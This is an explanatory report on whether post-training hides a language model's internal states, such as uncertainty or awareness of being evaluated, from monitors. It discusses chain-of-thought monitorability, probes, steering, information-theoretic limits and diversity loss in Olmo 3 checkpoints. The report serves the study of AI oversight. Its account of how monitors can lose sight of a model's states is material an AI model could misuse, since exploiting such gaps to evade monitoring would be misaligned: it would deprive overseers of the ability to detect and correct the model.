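# Does instruction tuning make different internal states of a language model look the same from outside?

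## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further to answer questions and follow requests, a phase called post-training. "Instruction tuning" strictly means the part of post-training that uses example answers, but people often use the term for the whole phase.

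Post-training makes a model's answers more uniform, but it may or may not make the model harder to monitor. A model that gives an answer may have good grounds for it or be close to guessing, and it may be processing the prompt as a safety test or as a request from a real user. This report calls such conditions internal states, without implying that the model has feelings. A monitor, which may be a person or another program, tries to infer these states from whatever it can observe. If guesses and well-founded answers read the same after tuning, a monitor that has only the text can no longer tell them apart, even if every answer has improved.

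The question is about what is usually called monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines this narrowly, as whether a monitor can use a model's written reasoning to detect dangerous actions. More broadly, it is how well a monitor can infer a given property from a given kind of observation. The kind of observation matters because a state can be easy to detect in a model's activations even when its answer shows no sign of it.

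### What each stage of training rewards

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage of training. Base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more for long documents. Every phase trains the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Where a text could continue in several ways, a model scores best by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs, so the objective favours variety. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the middle phase, so the base model has already seen some assistant-style text, and comparing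 it with the tuned model may understate the effect of tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns to predict text, but the text is now an example answer to a user's request. Training favors reproducing the example and gives no credit for a different answer that is equally good.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network to predict which answer people prefer and use its score as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead adjusts the model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, taking the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected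 ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Pairing the larger model's answers with poorer ones improved Olmo, although more SFT on the larger model's answers had made it worse. The model learns from whatever differs between the two answers, so if the better answers also sound more assured, it learns to sound more assured too.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the last stage. The model writes a group of answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. In mathematics, the score is 1 if the result matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For general chat, where no program can check the answer, Ettinger and colleagues had another language model grade it between 0 and 1. In mathematics, a lucky guess and a sound derivation both score 1 if they reach the correct result, so the reward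 does not train the model to keep them distinguishable.

Not every developer follows this order. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. One of them is the open model Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO. One line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RLVR, with no SFT. To attribute a change to a particular stage, researchers need the checkpoints from just before and just after it.

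None of these objectives includes a term for the information a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training a model on a task does not necessarily preserve distinctions in its written reasoning that matter only to someone monitoring it. Training does not necessarily erase those distinctions either. A grader that gives higher scores to candid admissions of doubt would help preserve them.

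### Activations, probes and steering

A language model usually has several dozen layers, and each one computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The activations at one position can depend on any earlier position but not on later ones. The model uses the final layer's activations at the last position to produce the next token. A researcher who has the model's weights can record any of these activations, or replace them and run the computation again.

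A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to recover some property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network at one place without changing it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a very simple probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the last-token activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction v. For a new prompt with activations a, the probe score is the dot product a · v, which is high if the activations resemble the "real user" cases and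 low if they resemble the "evaluator" ones.

The usual measure for such a score is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones. AUROC needs no cut-off, so a general bias towards one answer does not affect it.

A high probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and trained probes to make the same distinction. On short chat messages, the probes reached a median AUROC of about 0.83. (Laubrock reports a sensitivity index, d′, which converts directly into AUROC.) With shuffled labels they fell to 0.50, so they had not simply memorised the texts. But a classifier that used only word frequencies, without a language model,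 reached about 0.89. The probes had found surface cues in the prompt, which the activations carry but the model may or may not use.

Steering tests whether a model uses an internal state. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in the output. Heidari and colleagues scaled their direction v to the average length of the activations, then added or subtracted up to the full scaled vector. Strong steering can break a model, and Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. A changed output is therefore weak evidence without controls. Laubrock compared each steering direction with 100 control directions, drawn at random or from random splits of the texts.

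### What the monitor can see

Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time in state A and 40% of the time in state B, and that the two states are equally common. A monitor that sees one answer does best by guessing A after a "yes" and B after a "no", which is right 60% of the time. If it can repeat the prompt, guessing from the majority answer is right about 85% of the time with 25 answers and about 98% with 101. This works only if the prompt determines the state. If the state arises while the model is writing, each new answer may come from a different state.

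Anyone who can see the token probabilities can read the 60% and the 40% directly, without sampling. This helps most where the answers hardly vary. In 23 of 36 combinations of model version and text collection, Laubrock found that the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts. The probabilities behind that word still differed enough between texts to rank them. Activations give the fullest view, but only people with access to the weights can see them.

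Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is between the answer and the activations. It is text, but in reinforcement learning on outcomes only the final answer earns the reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training penalises in answers, such as an intent to misbehave. They add that training the answer can still affect the reasoning, since largely the same weights produce both. An experiment on "the output" has to specify whether that includes the reasoning.

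### Measuring what the output gives away

Write S for the state, H for the activations and Y for the output. The state leaves a trace in the activations and the model computes the output from the activations, which gives a chain: S → H → Y. The mutual information I(S;Y) is the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the state. In bits, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question,

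I(S;Y) = entropy(Y) − entropy(Y given S).

Entropy measures variety. The last term is the variety of answers within a single state, which is one way to measure output diversity. The term before it is the variety over both states together. If diversity within each state falls and the overall variety stays the same, the mutual information rises. The mutual information falls only if the overall variety shrinks by more than the variety within each state.

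In the example above, tuning might make the model say "yes" 99% of the time in both states, or 99% of the time in state A and 1% in state B.

| | "Yes" in state A | "Yes" in state B | Chance that two answers in the same state differ | State identified from one answer | I(S;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% | 48% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Tuned, states alike | 99% | 99% | 2% | 50% | 0 bits |
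| Tuned, states apart | 99% | 1% | 2% | 99% | 0.92 bits |

Diversity falls by the same amount in both tuned models, but the monitor performs at chance on one and is almost never wrong on the other. A loss of diversity alone therefore does not show whether states have become harder to distinguish.

Anwar and colleagues use a similar toy model for the link between a model's reasoning and its code. The mutual information is zero if the two vary independently or if the code never varies, and one bit if the reasoning determines which kind of code follows. They also point out that it is still one bit if the link is reversed. A model that said it was certain exactly when it was unsure would be perfectly informative, but it would mislead every reader who took its words at face value.

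Along the chain, information about the state can only shrink:

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;H).

This is the data-processing inequality. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) gives the intuition that information is lost when different messages become the same message, and no later processing can recover it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to language models, where the answer depends only on the internal representation and so cannot carry more information about the truth than the representation does. Token probabilities come between H and Y, so they also carry at least as much information as the answers sampled from them. H must include everything used to compute the output. The activations of one layer at one position are usually not enough, because later computation also uses other positions.

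### When the monitor also sees the prompt

A monitor can sometimes identify a model's internal state from the prompt alone. If the prompt says that a test is under way, a monitor that reads it will identify the state "tested" however tuning has changed the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a monitor that sees only the prompt and measures how much the reasoning adds. It proves that, for ideal monitors, the gain in accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the information (in nats) that the reasoning carries about the monitored property once the prompt is known. If the prompt already determines the property, both I and the gain are zero. An experimenter can withhold the prompt from the monitor, report the prompt-only score alongside the main result, or keep the prompt fixed and change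 the state another way, such as by steering.

Two states can merge inside a model only relative to a particular kind of probe, because the activations keep all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and that training by gradient descent on the usual prediction loss preserves this. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations. So if the prompt fixes a state S, the mutual information I(S;H) between that state and the activations H is at its maximum both before and after tuning.

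Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalize that relative notion in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their first example is an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans in full but is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. They define information relative to the set of predictors an observer can use. Under this definition, processing can add usable information, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Alain and Bengio saw this effect in the image classifier ResNet-50. The error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, although no layer can add information about the image that was not already in the input.

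A simple probe may miss a state that an attentive reader of the text would catch, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the state is gone. A monitor that reads the text can also miss a legible state. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's shortfall into two parts, either of which can cause this. In an information gap, the monitor wrongly predicts what output the reasoning will lead to. In an elicitation error, it wrongly classifies whether a given output has the property in question.

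### Three possible results

Post-training can affect a pair of internal states in one of three ways. The states may merge, so that neither a probe nor a reader of the text can tell them apart. They may stay distinct inside the model but come to look alike in the text, so that only a probe can tell them apart. Or they may become easier to tell apart from the text.

Laubrock's experiments include something close to each pattern. They test judgements about a text, where the truth is known, rather than states such as uncertainty. They therefore illustrate the patterns but don't show how common each is. The experiments used token probabilities to score the answers.

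Post-training can make a model's answers reflect a difference less well even though its internal states still encode it, as happens with authorship. When Gemma 3 12B judged whether a human or an AI wrote textbook summaries, the AUROC of its answers fell from about 0.88 in the base model to 0.68 after post-training, while probes of internal states on the same texts stayed above 0.95 in every model. Across all models and text collections, the answers got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons.

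On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", tuning did the opposite of merging in two models, whose answers became better at separating true from false. Probes separated them almost perfectly before and after tuning. The answers of the Apertus base model tended to rank false statements above true ones, scoring about 0.27, and SFT raised the score to the top of the scale. OLMo 2 rose from 0.71 to 0.99. The answers of two other base models already ranked the statements correctly. The closest result to merging was a slight decline in Olmo 3 Think on statements about miscellaneous facts, where the score fell from 0.87 to 0.83 for answers and from 0.91 to 0.88 for probes.

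Tuning may repair one judgement and damage another because its data contains examples of only the first. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of German news. The answers on fresh news articles scored about 0.42 without these judgements and above 0.99 with them. This shows that a small amount of training can determine whether an answer reflects what the activations already contain. It does not explain the original decline, because the ordinary conversations alone left the model's judgements close to those of the base model. The improvement carried over to other kinds of text written by other AI models, with scores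 of about 0.94 on segments of local newspaper articles and 0.84 on the textbook summaries. On the chat messages, however, the same training lowered the score to about 0.34, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat in the same way.

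## Olmo 3: how much variety in answers each training stage removes

Researchers call the loss of variety in a model's output mode collapse. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that often learned to produce only a few of the many kinds of picture in its training data. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of mode collapse in language models going back to 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus described it. In 2024 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, whether they were summaries of the same text or of different texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that the same study found no meaningful difference on general instructions.

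Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduces variety most. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) followed story writing through the training stages of two earlier Olmo models and found that DPO cut variety most, SFT less and RLVR hardly at all. Other researchers attributed the loss of variety in mathematical reasoning to SFT. This matters to developers because reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's attempts. If the attempts are all variants of one solution, improvement stalls (*PRISM*, 2026).

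### One base model, three lineages

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety in answers Olmo 3 loses at each training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from three lineages that share one base model.

The Think lineage, which reasons in writing, was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It was then trained with DPO, followed by RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.

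Models in the Instruct lineage answer directly. They go through the same three stages but start from the Think checkpoint after SFT rather than the base model. Their own SFT used about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, from a wider range of sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Six of the 13 checkpoints come from RL-Zero, the line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They differ in what they were rewarded for (mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture) and in how long they were trained.

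Karouzos and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same 15 tasks, which covered summaries, programming, mathematics, common misconceptions, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 answers for each prompt, removed any written reasoning and compared the rest.

### Two ways to put a number on variety

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over the 120 possible pairs among sixteen answers, so it is 0 for identical answers and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

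The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, or modes. To compute it, one puts the cosines in a 16-by-16 matrix, divides by 16 and finds the eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2. A score near 2 can also come from 16 answers that all differ slightly. If every pair is at a distance of 0.12, the score is about 1.9, though a reader might well call them 16 versions of one answer.

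Both measures use the same embeddings, so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm either result. Karouzos and colleagues therefore added a third measure, for wording, which counts the different sequences of one to five tokens across the 16 answers and adjusts for length. A fourth measure uses a classifier to judge whether the answers contradict each other.

### The loss at each stage

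Averaged over the 15 tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, followed by the percentage remaining in the final model.

| | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Kept | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Kept | RL-Zero: kept |
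|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 93 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 | 95 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 | 94 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −73 | −7 | +9 | 28 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23 | 105 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 | 100 |

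The −38 for Instruct compares Instruct after SFT with the base model. Instruct was trained from Think after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, so the second round of SFT restored 24 percentage points.

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The RL stage had a small effect on average, but it reduced Instruct's variety on grade-school maths by 37 points. All checkpoints ran at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens more strongly than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. This lowered the base model's embedding distance by about 11%, so the sampling settings do not explain the losses, and the comparison slightly understates them.

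RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these checkpoints had not improved much. On grade-school maths they got 50 to 61% right at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that training has barely changed will keep its variety. The code variant with longer training is an exception, since it improved from 2% to 66% on HumanEval while its embedding distance rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44.

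Variety of wording rose on average while variety of content fell. The average wording score went from 0.43 to about 0.58 in both lineages, although it dropped in grade-school maths and in writing code. On stories, Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied words to express the same content. Some of the rise may come from less repetition within single answers. The measure pools all 16 answers, so a model that repeats itself within one answer also scores low, and Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models often did this when asked for stories.

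### Answers without written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. They gave the Think checkpoints an empty block of reasoning, so that they answered at once. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on grade-school maths and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval, but embedding distance changed by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks.

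Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning recovers no variety and that the collapse lies in the model's weights. That is reasonable for those 12 tasks, but on the three summarisation tasks they report that embedding distance roughly doubled. It rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles and from 0.09 to 0.17 on the other. Quality also dropped. On one of the news sets, a language model acting as judge preferred Think's summary to the reference summary 98% of the time when Think reasoned, and only half the time when it didn't. Removing the reasoning therefore did increase variety on these tasks, though the added variety may be mostly bad summaries.

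### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

When a model goes from being right half the time to nearly always being right, its answers become more uniform, even if its correct answers vary as much as before. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore counts only a loss of variety among correct solutions as collapse, and treats the shift from wrong answers to right ones as successful learning.

Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of wrong answers on six tasks with checkable answers, by computing embedding distance once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys constraints such as a required format, real narrowing accounted for 83% of the lost variety. It accounted for 57 to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For MBPP, another programming set, they report 38%, but their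 averages for the final models imply 62 to 65%. Program structure also suggests real narrowing on MBPP, since the average structural distance between two correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

These shares are rough. The calculation includes only prompts with at least two correct answers, so the base model's average may come from easier problems than the tuned model's. The longer-trained code variant of RL-Zero still gave varied answers to HumanEval overall, but its correct programs varied less than the base model's (a distance of 0.07, against 0.12).

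Users only benefit when a model gives fewer wrong answers, but a monitor may lose information, because disagreement among wrong answers can be a sign that the model is unsure.

### Why training on a reward concentrates the answers

SFT narrows a model if the examples are narrow, and two teacher models with similar training supply a restricted range of them.

Preference training can narrow a model even without a narrow set of examples. In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence:

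KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, and p(y) is the new model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on every answer and positive otherwise. With r(y) for the reward, training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀).

A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers write β for the penalty itself, which is the inverse of β here.) Now define

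p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into (log Z − KL(p‖p\*))/β. Since Z does not depend on p, the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which means p = p\*. The optimum is the old probability times exp(βr), normalised.

Z cancels when one compares two answers, so their odds are multiplied by exp(β × the difference in reward). If two answers start at 50% each and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 10 the factor is e, about 2.7, and the split becomes 73 to 27. At β = 50 the factor is about 148 and the split becomes 99.3 to 0.7, so an answer that is only slightly worse almost disappears.

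GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse does not require a bad optimiser, because a perfect one would also reach a concentrated distribution. Their example of weak regularisation is a penalty of 0.001, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At that value, the same reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰.

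*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and presents it as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The two results are compatible because the proof shows only that every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. At β = 50, a set of 16 samples would still contain the losing answer only about one time in ten.

When two answers receive the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. RLVR usually gives correct answers the same reward, so a correct solution that starts out 99 times rarer than another is still 99 times rarer at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable. In their experiments, this increased variety without lowering quality.

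The formula fits some stages of Olmo 3 better than others. It applies to DPO, which aims at an optimum of this form. Olmo 3's RL stage has no KL penalty, which amounts to an infinite β. Any answer with less than the top reward should then vanish, but the formula doesn't explain why some correct answers would displace others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. The ideal model would give only correct answers, in their old proportions, but a real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, those with the highest share of correct answers tend to concentrate on a few of them, and a weak KL penalty pushes training towards those distributions. This qualitative prediction would explain Instruct's 37-point loss on grade-school maths, but not Think's small gains in its own RL stage.

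### People prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues locate a further cause in the preference data. If annotators like familiar text for its own sake, the reward contains a bonus for typicality, which Zhang and colleagues model as

r(y) = true quality + α log p₀(y).

In the formula for the optimum, this bonus raises each answer's old probability to the power γ = 1 + αβ. Equally good answers differ only in their old probability, so training shifts probability from the rare ones to the common ones. With γ = 5, for example, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12.

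Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This dataset therefore shows the bias, but these values of α cannot simply be put into the formula, because α depends on the scale of the ratings and they used the average log-probability per token.

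This also may not explain much of Olmo 3's loss of variety. Think's preference pairs simply ranked a large model's answers above a small one's, and Instruct's data added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Human taste could influence the data only through the models that wrote or judged the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to get variety back without training. They ask the model for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about 67% of the base model's level. The probabilities may not cause this gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that simply asking for all the answers works about as well or better.

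Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the loss of variety through changes at inference time alone, when the model is already in use. That seems too strong, because the only such change they tested was removing the model's reasoning. Peeperkorn and colleagues got more varied stories from tuned models by leaving out the chat template, the fixed markup that surrounds a user's message. Part of the variety evidently survives in the weights but doesn't show when someone asks for a single answer in the usual format.

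### Data or method

Skobelev and colleagues show that more SFT can make a model's answers more varied, which suggests that SFT does not narrow models by its nature. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, then divide the model's rate by the rate for the people it should imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

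They fine-tuned four small models, all already instruction-tuned, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Very small datasets could move a model further from human variety. Qwen3.5-2B, which began closest to it, reached 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

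On programming problems, two models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. The researchers compared the programs by structure because exact matches are too rare. They also prove that the gap between the two rates is at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the target distribution and q is the model's distribution. A model that imitates its target closely enough must therefore match its variety.

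This suggests that Think's 62% loss came more from the training examples than from SFT as a method. A model that faithfully imitates two similar teachers should give answers about as uniform as theirs. Instruct's SFT also supports this explanation, since a model that had already collapsed regained variety when trained on broader data. The explanation would also account for why earlier studies, which looked at models trained on different data, disagreed about which stage was responsible.

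The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though, because the Think and Instruct datasets differ in format, content and number of sources, and the two lineages start from different checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues leave experiments that change the data directly to future work.

In preference training, the method itself causes more of the loss of variety. More data does not remove the reweighting by exp(βr), as Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, and GX-Chen and colleagues restored variety by changing only the reward. The two lineages also finished at nearly the same level, 38% and 34%, after quite different routes. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not the level it falls to.

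They suggest that dropping the KL penalty might raise that level. The formula gives little support for this, because a weaker penalty means a larger β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists KL constraints among the remedies for collapse. Instruct still lost variety during its RL stage, which had no KL penalty.

### Variety within a state and differences between states

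All the Olmo 3 figures compare answers to the same prompt, so they measure variety within a single state. In the earlier yes-or-no example, that variety shrank by the same amount whether the states became easier or harder to tell apart. Karouzos and colleagues did not put a model into two different states and compare the answers.

Embeddings of whole answers are also a coarse measure for this purpose, because they mainly reflect what a text is about and may hardly change when a "probably" is added to a paragraph. The researchers discarded the written reasoning, where some states might be easier to read. They also did not record activations, so their conclusion that the collapse lies in the weights is based only on outputs. They warn that a model could look collapsed and still preserve the viewpoints that matter most. For instance, it might give the same answer 16 times to one prompt and a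 different answer 16 times when the context changes.

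## Value perspectives: does the answer still change when the context does?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a tuned model's answers still change with the context. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values and checked throughout training whether the models could still take the other side on request.

### Training a model towards one side

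Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end, or pole, of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions come from Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures. One runs from comfort with uncertainty to a wish for predictability, and one of its questions is whether to plan a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open. Others cover individual choice versus loyalty to a group, and respect for hierarchy.

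In twelve runs, they trained one copy of a model to always choose one pole of each dimension and a second copy to always choose the other. Averaging over each pair cancels the model's initial leaning. They held back every question about work or family and a third of the others, and the results below use only these unseen questions. They ran SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its runs test the effect of further training on a tuned model.

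This training is much harsher than ordinary post-training. Every example pushes the model the same way on a single dimension, whereas a developer's data mixes many tasks and values. With this narrow set-up, the researchers can attribute a loss to the one-sided signal, but they can't use its size to estimate the loss in a commercial model. They also ran each configuration only once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

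### Default, steerability and recognition

One of the three things Dierking and colleagues measured at each checkpoint was default collapse, which occurs when the model's choices concentrate on one pole in prompts that name no perspective. They scored it as the share of questions on which the model prefers the pole it was trained on.

In-context steerability is the model's ability to adopt a perspective given in the prompt, as distinct from steering by adding vectors to activations. Here the prompt describes one pole as a principle and instructs the model to follow it, even when the model would otherwise recommend something else. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching option under each pole's prompt.

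For recognition, the model gets the same question and options with a description of one pole, and must choose the option that fits the description better. The prompt also includes a statement that the model's own preference does not matter. Again, the model must choose correctly for both poles.

In all three tests the model answers A or B, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. A question counts only if the model answers correctly for both poles, so random guessing would pass about 25% of questions, and a model that picks the same option whatever the prompt describes would pass none. A score near zero therefore means that the model keeps picking the same option rather than guessing at random.

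### How far each score falls

Under SFT, the default saturated early in the first pass through the training questions, and by the end Llama-3.1 chose the trained pole on 100% of unseen questions. Steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of a pass, and to 0.9% after three passes. Recognition fell from 76% to 11%. The results were almost the same on work and family, two topics absent from training, so the models had learned a general leaning.

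A mismatch between training and testing could have produced these numbers. The researchers trained Llama on whole answer sentences but tested it on letters, and three of the twelve final models gave almost no probability to either letter. But steerability was no higher than 0.9% even in the six models that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability.

The DPO results show most clearly that a model's default can collapse while the model stays steerable. At every β that Dierking and colleagues tried on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely. But steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20, where the KL penalty is weaker. So two models can give the same answers to neutral prompts even though one still responds to context and the other mostly doesn't.

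With RLHF, the default moved to the trained pole more gradually, from 52% at β = 5 to 69% at β = 20 and at least 86% at β = 50 and above. This is close to what the exponential reweighting formula predicts. Steerability and recognition declined over training at every β, and declined faster at larger β. I put less weight on these runs because the training objective only compares the two options with each other and does nothing to keep their combined probability high.

 

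At β = 10, the final models gave the two letters only 13% of the probability, and a judge model rejected 31% of their free answers as malformed. So part of the lost steerability may be due to general damage to the models.

At β = 1,000, the default reached 93% when a quarter of the simulated annotators preferred the opposite pole, and 92% when all of them agreed. This much disagreement made little difference because the reward model had still learned to rank the majority's option higher on nearly every question. With a 55/45 split, the default reached 70%.

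### Free answers change later and less

Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and let the models answer in a few sentences. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored each answer from 1 to 7. A score of 7 means full agreement with the trained pole in the table's second row, and with the opposite pole that the prompt requested in the third row. A score of 4 is neutral in both rows.

| Llama-3.1 under SFT | Start | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
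|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: steerable questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Free answers: no perspective requested | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free answers: opposite pole requested | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

The new default carried over to prose, although the models had trained only on multiple choice. The models remained much more steerable in prose, however. After 1,314 updates, they chose the trained option under both instructions on almost every multiple-choice question, but when writing freely they still leaned towards the opposite pole when prompted to.

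On a single scale where higher scores are closer to the trained pole, answers at the start averaged 6.28 when the prompt requested that pole and 1.72 when it requested the other, a gap of about 4.6 points. At the end, the averages were 6.59 and 2.88, a gap of 3.7. About four fifths of the gap therefore remained in prose answers, although it had almost disappeared from the multiple-choice answers.

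### "Can't" and "won't"

When a model fails to follow a requested perspective, Dierking and colleagues check whether it passes the recognition test on the same question. If it doesn't, they call this a "can't" failure, meaning the model cannot tell which option matches the perspective. If it does, they call it a "won't" failure, meaning the model recognises the match but chooses the other option.

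By this measure, most failures are "can't" failures. The final Llama models recognised both poles on 11% of questions and followed both on 0.9%, so "won't" failures occurred on about one question in ten. The two scores also fell at similar rates during training.

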